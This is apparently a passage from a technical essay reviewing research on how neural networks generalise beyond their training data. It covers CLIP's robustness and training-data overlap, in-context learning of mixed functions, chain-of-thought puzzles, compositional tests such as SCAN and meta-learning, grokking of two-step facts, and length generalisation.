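Years of work on training methods had produced little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and similar tests, but OpenAI's CLIP showed a lot in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and it learns from captioned images. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a tench" for every class, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. CLIP can therefore sort images into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet, an ability researchers call zero-shot classification.

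Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP's advantage is much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of CLIP scored 63.4 per cent on ImageNet and 42.3 per cent on the drawings. An ordinary model with 68 per cent on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14 per cent on the drawings, so CLIP's effective robustness there was at least 28 points.

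CLIP differed from earlier models in its 400 million training images from the web, its use of captions instead of class labels, its loss, and its prompts written in ordinary language. Fang and colleagues tested these possible explanations for its robustness separately. For 463,622 ImageNet images, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written on Flickr. They trained one set of models on this text and another on the class labels, using the same images. At a given accuracy on the standard test set, both sets had roughly the same accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP made the models more accurate, but no more robust than expected from their accuracy.

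They then did the reverse, keeping a broad set of images and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, is well above the ImageNet line. They took a network that had learned from the same photographs without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests, close to CLIP's 37.9 and 19.9. Other contrastive losses, applied to ImageNet images, gave little or no effective robustness, and changing the prompts didn't help either. The number of images alone can't explain CLIP's robustness, since training on random subsets moves a model along the line.

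That leaves the choice of images. Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of the web images, but their experiments compare whole collections, which differ in many other ways. For example, a web collection may contain many images like those in the test.

### Removing familiar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04 per cent. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35 per cent of the drawings least similar to its training images, and up to 69 per cent of those with near-duplicates in the training set.

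Next they removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s$ of two images by the angle between their embeddings in an existing CLIP network. For each test drawing $t$, they deleted every training image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x')$$

The full training set had 201 million images, including ImageNet. Deleting 8.3 million of them left a set that was no closer to any of the drawings than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent, but the line for ordinary models predicts only about 14 per cent at the model's ImageNet accuracy of 68.3 per cent. Near-duplicates and close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

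But deleting the drawings that resembled a test drawing of a dog left many drawings of cats, cars and chairs, and the model could still have learned from those how drawings relate to photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this, and doubted that anyone could specify exactly which images belong to a style.

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the images into natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether an image preserved fine texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort a deduplicated half of LAION. At least 7.9 per cent of that half, or 16 million images, were renditions. Renditions still made up at least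 6.4 per cent of the pruned data from the earlier study.

They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, some with renditions and some without, and tested them on sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
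| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Training CLIP without renditions cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised its accuracy on photographs. So most of CLIP's success with drawings came from having seen drawings, though not necessarily of the same things. The gap didn't close as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Throughout that range, the model trained on photographs was about 40 per cent as accurate on most rendition tests as one trained on a random sample of the same size.

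The remaining 17.8 per cent accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Training on more photographs also improved accuracy on renditions, and it reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy. However, some of the 17.8 per cent may be due to leakage. The researchers set their classifier so that about 98 per cent of the images it labelled natural would be natural, so around a million of the 57 million could have been something else.

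The result also doesn't apply to every shift. The model trained only on photographs kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on three tests made of photographs, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. It may have learned this robustness from web photographs taken at odd angles, but nobody has tested this by removing them from the training data, and they would be harder to define than drawings.

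Whether these experiments support the sceptic's first premise depends on what "near" means. If it means "resembling a particular training image", CLIP's results on drawings contradict the premise, because removing the closest training images barely reduced accuracy. If it means "in a style that occurs in training", the premise is roughly right about drawings, with an exception of 17.8 per cent.

### How often a concept occurs

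Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, occurred in five collections of captioned images. For their main counts, a concept had to appear in both the image and its caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 text-to-image models.

Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a concept that occurs $n$ times,

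$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

so every tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If ten times as many pictures of a bird raise accuracy by 10 points, then a rise of 30 points takes a thousand times as many. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare compared with the size of the collections, so this matters for most of them.

The trend held when the researchers removed 50 million training images similar to the tests. They also collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 especially rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because obscure snakes and birds may be hard to tell apart however many pictures a model is trained on. That concern is weaker because the same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial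 images with a different mix of concepts.

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that so-called zero-shot performance depends mostly on concepts that were in the models' training data. But in their own results, each extra point on ImageNet among the larger models went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap between the two was closing.

Accuracy on individual classes can also differ sharply from the average. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) lists 29 ImageNet classes that occur fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that dataset was right at least half the time on 12 of them, including one class with three examples, on which its accuracy was 100 per cent. Its accuracy was 48 and 20 per cent on two dog breeds that apparently never occurred in the dataset. The count may have missed a few pictures, and a name like "Dandie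 Dinmont Terrier" helps a model that has already learned what terriers look like. Even so, a model that can recognise a class after a handful of examples has learned most of what it needs from other classes.

How often a concept appears in the training data affects how efficiently a model learns it, but even a rare concept belongs to the training distribution. Poor performance on rare concepts therefore shows that a model can do badly on inputs inside the support of that distribution, without showing what happens outside it.

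### Lines, waves and sliding tiles

The same question applies to language models, but their collections of training text are too large and varied to sort as neatly as pictures. Some researchers therefore train transformers on artificial data that they control completely.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on numerical sequences. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of one hidden function, in the order $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The function changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to infer it from the prompt, which is a form of in-context learning.

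In one experiment, half of the sequences came from straight lines and half from cosine waves. After training, the model recognised which kind of function a prompt came from and continued it well. The researchers then gave it points from a weighted sum of the two:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \text{line}(x) + (1 - w) \cdot \text{wave}(x)$$

The predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, because the sum was close to a pure line or a pure wave, but they became erratic and didn't fit the points in the prompt when both parts mattered.

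Like Reizinger and colleagues' broken prompts, these sums never occurred in training, so even a model with a perfect training loss could fail on them. The experiment supports the sceptic's second premise in that this transformer's inductive bias determined the result, and that bias didn't lead the model to add the two functions together.

Another experiment tested waves of unusual frequency. In training, the frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than about 100 of a billion sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. The training distribution gave every positive frequency some probability, so the extreme ones were technically in its support, but this made no practical difference, as with the 400-kilometre trip that has a one-in-a-billion chance.

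*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a more vivid example. Bhatia trained a GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, on a million solutions of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. Each solution listed the starting board and every move a teaching program made to solve it. The model solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

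It then failed on a board that needed a single move. It made several wrong moves, the first with a probability of more than 97 per cent, and finally tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no starting board that easy.

Yet every training solution ended with a board one move from completion, followed by the right move. The model had trained on that move a million times, but always at the end of a long game and never straight after the starting board. A person would see the same position in both cases, but the model had to reconstruct it from the starting board and the list of moves, and an empty list was unlike anything in training. Whether the easy board was near the training data thus depends on whether one compares positions or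 sequences.

### Chain of thought under three kinds of shift

Large language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. If the steps work like a general procedure, they should help with unfamiliar problems too. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using puzzles with short strings of letters. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

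The tasks use two basic operations. R replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and S moves the first letter to the end. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write down the intermediate string as well as the answer. For RS, ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN.

The models got the full chain right every time on pairs of operations from training. They got it right 0.01 per cent of the time on a new pair of familiar operations, and never on tasks with an operation absent from training. The next table shows results for the intermediate steps and the final answer separately.

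| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps right (%) | Answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100 | 0.01 |
| RS | SR | 0 | 100 |
| SR | RS | 0 | 100 |

In the bottom two rows, the model applied the operations in the order it had learned, but the answer was still right because the order makes no difference. SR turns ABCD into BCDA and then into OPQN, the same result as RS. The second row is odder because the correct answer was in the question. Applying R twice moves every letter 26 places, which gives back the original string. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the most similar task from training, and that a fluent chain of steps does not prove that the answer follows from it.

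For the shift in length, the researchers trained models on strings of four letters. These models failed on strings of three and five, often by adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained only on tasks with a fixed number of operations also failed on tasks with a different number. For the shift in format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Insertions hurt performance the most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations hurt it more than changes to the rest of the question.

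The paper also offers a theorem. If the loss is never more than $B$, it bounds the average loss on the test distribution by

$$\hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, $n$ the number of examples, $1-\delta$ the probability that the bound holds and $\Delta$ the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. This can't explain the failures. When $\Delta$ is 1, the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss there can be, so it permits any result from perfect to hopeless. The bound also lacks a term for the number of functions the learner could choose from, like the $\ln N$ in the ordinary guarantee. Without one, it holds for a model fixed in advance but not for a model fitted to the sample. A network that had memorised random labels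 would violate it.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but training on only two operations and three pairs does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data that included the missing task, it learned the task quickly even when the task made up only about 0.015 per cent of the data. They take this as a sign that models depend on patterns in their training data. It also resembles the Waterbirds result, where the network already had a useful feature and needed only a few examples to start relying on it.

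### Do small models represent large ones?

These results may not apply to large language models. The transformer that learned lines and waves had 9.5 million parameters, while a large language model has billions. It was also trained on only two families of functions, whereas web text contains a huge variety of tasks, many of which combine other tasks. A model trained on thousands of kinds of combination might learn to combine tasks in general. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that treated numbers as words, as a language model would, but couldn't get its loss down. They also say it is unclear what a "function class" would be in ordinary language.

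Zhao and colleagues found that increasing model size alone, with the training tasks held fixed, doesn't remove the problem. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and saw similar failures at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter puzzles and saw similar trends.

However, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of puzzles teaches it to answer in a narrow way, and doesn't show what the same model would do if someone explained both operations in the prompt and asked for a new combination. The objection about variety still applies, because every model in the study learned the puzzles from the same few tasks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may miss much of the richness of natural language.

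The CLIP experiments used up to about 200 million real images, which makes them closer to practice, and their results support both sides. Breadth of data mattered far more than the training method, as the sceptic would expect. But breadth in one respect also helped in others, since photographs improved the recognition of drawings and common classes apparently helped with rare ones.

### When nobody outside can see the training data

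Outsiders usually can't check what was in a large commercial model's training data, but they can test the model on altered versions of well-known problems. If a model solves a published arithmetic problem but fails when the names and numbers change, it was probably relying on the original wording. Adding an irrelevant remark tests whether the model ignores information that doesn't affect the answer. A counterfactual version changes the rule, for example by asking for $27 + 35$ in base nine, where the answer is 63.

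The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues cite it among the findings that distracting phrases and changes of symbols, which should make no difference, can cause large drops in accuracy. These findings, from 2025 or earlier, are good evidence that models of that time depended on surface details, but they can't show how later models behave.

A passing result on such a test is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the rule or may have trained on thousands of variants of the same problem. Once a test is public, developers can deliberately train models on altered problems, so the alterations are no longer outside the training distribution. Similarly, drawings were a distribution shift for ImageNet models but an ordinary part of CLIP's training data.

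Researchers could settle part of the dispute over CLIP because LAION is public and a training run took only several days on one machine with four or eight graphics processors. OpenAI has not released the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP. Outsiders can't search a commercial language model's training text for similar problems or retrain the model without those problems. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their account, since they can't measure how far a question is from training data they can't see.

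When a model's training data is secret, a sceptic can explain any correct answer by supposing that the data contained something similar, and an optimist can suppose that it didn't. If the sceptic always makes that assumption, no result could count against the first premise, and it becomes circular again. Testing models on previously unsolved problems partly avoids this difficulty, because the training data can't contain the solutions, although it may contain every idea that a solution needs.

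## New combinations of familiar parts

Training data can contain every idea needed to solve a problem without ever combining them. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling inputs whose parts all occurred in training but whose combination could not have occurred there.

Suppose an input has parts $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$. The support of each part is the set of values it takes in training, and the joint support is the set of combinations that training can produce. A compositional test uses inputs whose parts each lie within their own support but whose combination lies outside the joint support. The camel on a lawn is an example if camels and lawns both occur in the collection but never together. Such inputs are still inside Marcus's training space.

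### A price list with 81 gaps

Suppose a café offers ten breads and ten fillings, so its price list is a grid of 100 cells. A learner sees the price of every filling on white bread and of cheese on every bread. These prices fill one row and one column, or 19 cells, since cheese on white belongs to both. The learner has now seen every bread and every filling, but only 19 of the 100 combinations, which leaves 81 unseen.

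If each price is the sum of a price for the bread and a price for the filling, $f(i,j) = a_i + b_j$, the 19 cells determine all the others:

$$f(i,j) = f(i,1) + f(1,j) - f(1,1)$$

If a sandwich's price is the sum of a bread price and a filling price, and cheese on white costs 4 pounds, cheese on rye 5 and ham on white 6, then ham on rye costs $5 + 6 - 4 = 7$ pounds. But if the café can set every price as it likes, the 19 known prices determine none of the other 81, and ham on rye could cost 2 pounds or 20.

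Even with sums, the known cells must include every part and connect every bread with every other through shared fillings to determine the remaining cells. Ten cells on the diagonal, with each bread paired with a different filling, include every part but share no fillings. Raising the price of one bread and lowering the price of its filling by the same amount leaves all ten cells unchanged but changes the other cells in that bread's row and that filling's column, so the diagonal determines no other cell.

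A linear model with one weight per bread and one per filling gets all 100 prices right once it fits the 19, because it can only represent sums. A model with a separate weight for every cell learns nothing about the other 81. Gradient descent can train both models on the same examples, and their design determines which one generalises.

### A theorem about parts and coverage

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend this reasoning from sums to many other ways of combining parts. They consider functions of the form

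$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Their main example is a picture of two simple shapes on a black background. The variable $z_1$ lists the position, size, colour and outline of the first shape. The function $\varphi_1$ draws that shape, $\varphi_2$ draws the second, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other.

The theorem concerns a model that has the same $C$ and the same division into parts, but has to learn the component functions $\varphi_k$. If it matches $f$ exactly on the training distribution, it also matches $f$ on every new combination, provided that training covers every value of each part and reveals each component completely. The second requirement depends on $C$. For each value of part $k$, there must be a finite set $P'$ of training points that share this value and satisfy

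$$\operatorname{rank} \sum_{p \in P'} \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\big(\varphi(p)\big) = M$$

where $M$ is the number of values in the component's output, such as the colour values in a drawing. In the picture example, this means that every pixel of the shape at the back must be visible in at least one training picture, so the shape in front has to appear in several places. The functions must also be smooth, and the model's components must agree with the true ones at one training point.

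The proof recovers each component from its slopes. When the output is a sum of components, its slope with respect to $z_k$ is the slope of $\varphi_k$ alone, whatever the other parts are. Once training has covered every value of $z_k$, adding up the slopes from the known starting point gives all of $\varphi_k$.

Wiedemer and colleagues compared two networks of about the same size. One drew the two shapes separately and then overlaid them, and the other drew the whole picture at once. In the harder version of the task, one shape varied during training while the other stayed close to a fixed configuration, like the row and column of the price list. The table gives a score that is 1 for perfect pictures and 0 for a model that always outputs the average picture.

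| Training combinations | Network | Score on familiar combinations | Score on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all | Whole picture | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Random sample of all | Separate shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Row and column | Whole picture | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| Row and column | Separate shapes | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The whole-picture network could draw all the combinations after training on a random sample of them, but after training on the row and column it did worse than the average picture would have. The other network also failed when the data broke the theorem's conditions. When training left out a band of positions, its errors appeared in exactly that band. When the two shapes always overlapped heavily, its score on all combinations fell to 0.59. The conditions are not necessary, however, since a version with transparent drawings scored 0.98 even though no training set can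 satisfy the rank condition for it.

The theorem assumes that the designer supplies $C$ and that the training data list the parts of every picture. Its guarantee doesn't cover a model whose fit to the training distribution is close but not exact. For language, nobody knows $C$ in advance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) claims a necessary and sufficient condition that applies to any network and doesn't require a known $C$. Part of the condition is that the network's computation has the same structure as the task, which leaves open when ordinary training produces such a network.

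### Learning to "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested recurrent networks for this ability. These networks read a sentence word by word and were then the standard method for machine translation. The test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.

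When trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. But a random split leaves little in the test set that is new. Many commands join two phrases with "and" or "after", and even when the training set held only 2 per cent of all commands, it contained every individual phrase in the test set, about eight times each on average.

In a stricter test, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, along with all the uses of "walk", "run" and "look". The training data therefore included both "jump" and "twice", but never in the same command. The best of 180 network designs got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

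On the same test with "turn left", the network scored 90.3 per cent. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs. The action LTURN also appeared in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so the network had practised using it in context, whereas JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump" alone. The network's internal vectors for the commands fit this explanation. The nearest command to "run" was "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means identical direction), while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

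The test was arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data showed that "jump" belongs with "walk" rather than in a class of its own. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the set-up may be too opaque for a network, so they added some commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. This improvement was gradual, as expected if the network relied on similarity. A learner that had discovered the rule "$x$ twice means do $x$ two times" should have needed very few examples.

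Success was also uneven. In the "turn left" test, one typical network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. In a small English–French experiment, another network was trained on a thousand copies of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective. It then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

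*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found the same failure with new combinations of familiar words, so the problem wasn't limited to a verb that the network had seen in only one context. But SCAN is an imperfect test. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

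### A new language in every example

Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a model built from standard transformer components with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They reported an error rate of 0.22 per cent on the "jump" test, compared with 99.27 per cent for a transformer with ordinary training.

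In MLC, each training example, called an episode, uses a small invented language. The network receives some phrases with their meanings, followed by a new phrase to interpret. In one such language, "dax" means a red disc, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. "Dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" swaps the parts before and after it. The network might then have to interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

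The network trained on 100,000 episodes with different words, colours and rules. Memorising what "dax" means doesn't help if the word means something else in the next episode. To lower its loss, the network has to work out the words' meanings from the lesson and apply the rules to them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns each new language only by reading its lesson.

For SCAN, the researchers swapped the meanings of words of the same type between episodes. This gave the network evidence that verbs are interchangeable, which it had lacked in 2017. But the researchers had to know which words were of the same type.

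Lake and Baroni also compared their network with 25 people, who saw 14 phrases with their meanings and then interpreted ten new ones. The people were right 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. These figures are close partly because the researchers had trained the network to make typical human errors at about the human rate. The best of ten trained networks made no errors when they took its most probable answer each time.

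### Competence or practice?

Lake and Baroni present this result as an answer to a well-known 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who observed that some abilities occur together. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that builds sentences out of symbols has both abilities by default, but a neural network might have one without the other.

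Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that the challenge was to explain why such abilities go together, and that a network's good behaviour doesn't explain this. They also question how good the behaviour is. In their view, MLC is closer to pretraining on a wide family of tasks than to learning how to learn.

To test this, they reused the language and lesson from the comparison with people and changed only the final phrase. Of 100 random phrases, the network interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. The colours are arbitrary labels, but for one phrase that the network sometimes got right, its accuracy depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the lesson. It was right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was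 yellow.

They then tested the network on rules that produced more or fewer discs than the two to eight it had seen in training. It could learn from a lesson that a word means "repeat three times", but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". A new network trained without any rules that produced four discs couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either, even though it had practised three and five, so the longer output may not be the only reason nine was hard. They expect that people would easily learn "repeat four times" in the same situation, but they didn't test any.

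Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test languages were. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation languages had the same rules as a language used in training. In the worst case, the network got 41 per cent of phrases right and regularly confused a word for "twice" with one for "thrice". The overlap in rules doesn't affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had excluded the language used there from training, along with any version of it that differed only in its words and colours.

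The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Lake and Baroni had themselves written that MLC works when a new episode comes from the same distribution as the training episodes, and that it won't enable a standard network to handle episodes from outside it. Their network also got every command wrong in the part of SCAN that requires outputs longer than any in training.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes two loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent trains the network on many episodes, and the network generalises to similar episodes, which are in distribution. In the inner loop, the trained network reads one lesson and generalises to phrases that are out of distribution relative to that lesson. The paper suggests that human compositionality may also be inner-loop generalisation. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by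 providing incentives and practice*, argue that language models get some of the same practice because they learn to predict sequences from very diverse data.

The sceptic's first premise applies to the outer loop, where training episodes change the weights. MLC succeeds on new episodes close to the training episodes, so its results don't contradict the premise. They do show that a standard transformer can learn to use a word as a variable, at least within a family of tasks chosen in advance. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method to puzzles about shapes in space, but the model must still be trained on this wider family of tasks.

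### Two facts in a row

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that the same kind of transformer passed one compositional test and completely failed another. They explained the difference by looking inside the network.

The first task was to chain two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and put all 40,000 facts in the training data. They also included many two-step conclusions, all drawn from a random 95 per cent of the facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only on their own, like "jump" in SCAN.

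The transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it still got wrong at least 90 per cent of the unseen conclusions from the first group of facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, an instance of grokking. Its accuracy on conclusions from the second group was still zero after 2 million steps.

The second task was to compare two entities, such as deciding which of two people is younger, given their ages. Again, some facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a comparison. This time, after a similar delay, the transformer also compared the entities in those facts correctly.

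To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced chosen activations in the network with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. In the chaining task, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the intermediate entity, Michelle. The upper layers then looked up the second fact, her year of birth. Facts stored in the lower layers aren't accessible to the upper layers, so the second fact has to be stored in the upper layers too. Training encourages this only if the fact occurs as the second step of some training example, and the facts in the second group never did. The network could therefore find Michelle but not her year of birth, which the upper layers had never learned.

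In the comparison task, the lower layers looked up both ages in parallel, and the upper layers only compared them. The network needed only one copy of each fact, so it could also compare facts it had learned in isolation.

The failure resembles the one in Marcus's identity task, where learning to copy one digit didn't affect the weights for another. The remedy is also similar, as a transformer that used the same weights in several layers did better on the second group of facts. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested transformers of this kind on new facts and reports that even those with the right circuit may not generalise as expected. It also reports that grokking and the circuit can each occur without the other.

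Wang and colleagues attribute the long delay to how much each solution has to store. Their main experiment had 7.2 training conclusions for every fact in the first group, or about 274,000 conclusions in total. A network that memorises the conclusions has to store them as well as the 40,000 facts. One that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less. But this solution stores less partly because it leaves out second copies that the training data never require, including the ones that the compositional test needs.

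### More data or more combinations

This also explains why more data of the same kind didn't help. The network needed examples that used those facts as second steps, and the extra data contained none. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of entities but kept the ratio of conclusions to facts the same, accuracy on the second group stayed at zero. Larger models learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

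Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found something similar in vision models. They separately varied the number of images, the variety of concepts and the share of possible combinations in the training data. Greater variety improved performance on new combinations, and the number of images did not explain the improvement.

When training covered more of the combinations, the models developed representations in which concepts add up. The list of numbers for a red cube was roughly a contribution from "red" plus one from "cube", as in the café's price list. Uselis and colleagues prove that a model with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. The models learned the structure from sufficiently varied data, whereas in the price list and in Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem the designer had to supply the way the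 parts combine. This is evidence against the strong form of the second premise, in which the task has no influence on what happens away from the examples.

Large pretrained models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Both did better than chance on new combinations but still made errors.

For language models, the evidence on these tests is older. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite Lake and Baroni's finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 58 per cent on the invented-language task, and in 2025 *Compositional-ARC* still described language models as struggling with such tests. Neither shows how the models of late 2026 would do.

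## Longer problems than those in training

Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network could handle new combinations of words, but not outputs longer than those in training. Length generalisation is the ability to learn a task from short instances and then solve longer ones. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) defines the problem as training on inputs of length at most $L$ and testing on longer ones.

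Problems longer than those in training provide an unusually clear test of generalisation beyond the training distribution. If no training example is longer than $L$, every longer problem lies outside the support of the training distribution, and anyone can check this without looking inside the network. The same rule applies at every length, so each test problem has a correct answer, whereas a letter shown to a digit classifier has none.

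Longer problems give a network more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, ten steps are all right 90 per cent of the time, twenty steps 82 per cent and a hundred steps 37 per cent. A network that has learned the right procedure can therefore become gradually less accurate as problems get longer, but its accuracy would not collapse just beyond $L$.

### From 10 digits to 20

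Suppose a transformer learns to add numbers of up to 10 digits and then has to add 20-digit numbers. Transformers move information between the symbols of a text by attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. An average ignores order, so most transformers give each symbol a position embedding, a list of numbers that marks its place. In the simplest scheme, training adjusts a separate list for each position.

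A sum of two 10-digit numbers with an 11-digit answer takes up 33 positions, including the plus and equals signs. A sum of two 20-digit numbers with a 21-digit answer takes up 63. In the longer sum, positions 34 to 63 hold the last eight digits of the second number, the equals sign and the whole answer. No training example reaches these positions, so their embeddings keep their random starting values, like the untrained weights in Marcus's identity task.

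Trained embeddings would not be enough, because matching digits of the two numbers are 11 places apart in the 10-digit sum and 21 places apart in the 20-digit one, and they were never that far apart in training. The number of columns and the longest possible carry also double. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry runs through all ten columns, and a person handles it by starting from the right. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the whole carry before writing the first digit, using a fixed number of layers.

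### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether the memory a task requires predicts which networks can perform it on inputs longer than those in training. The Chomsky hierarchy, from the theory of computation, ranks tasks by the memory they need. Regular tasks need a fixed amount. For example, to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task called parity, a network only has to remember "odd" or "even" and switch at each 1. Reversing a string is a context-free task and needs a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be taken. Duplicating a string is context-sensitive and needs something like a tape that can be rewound.

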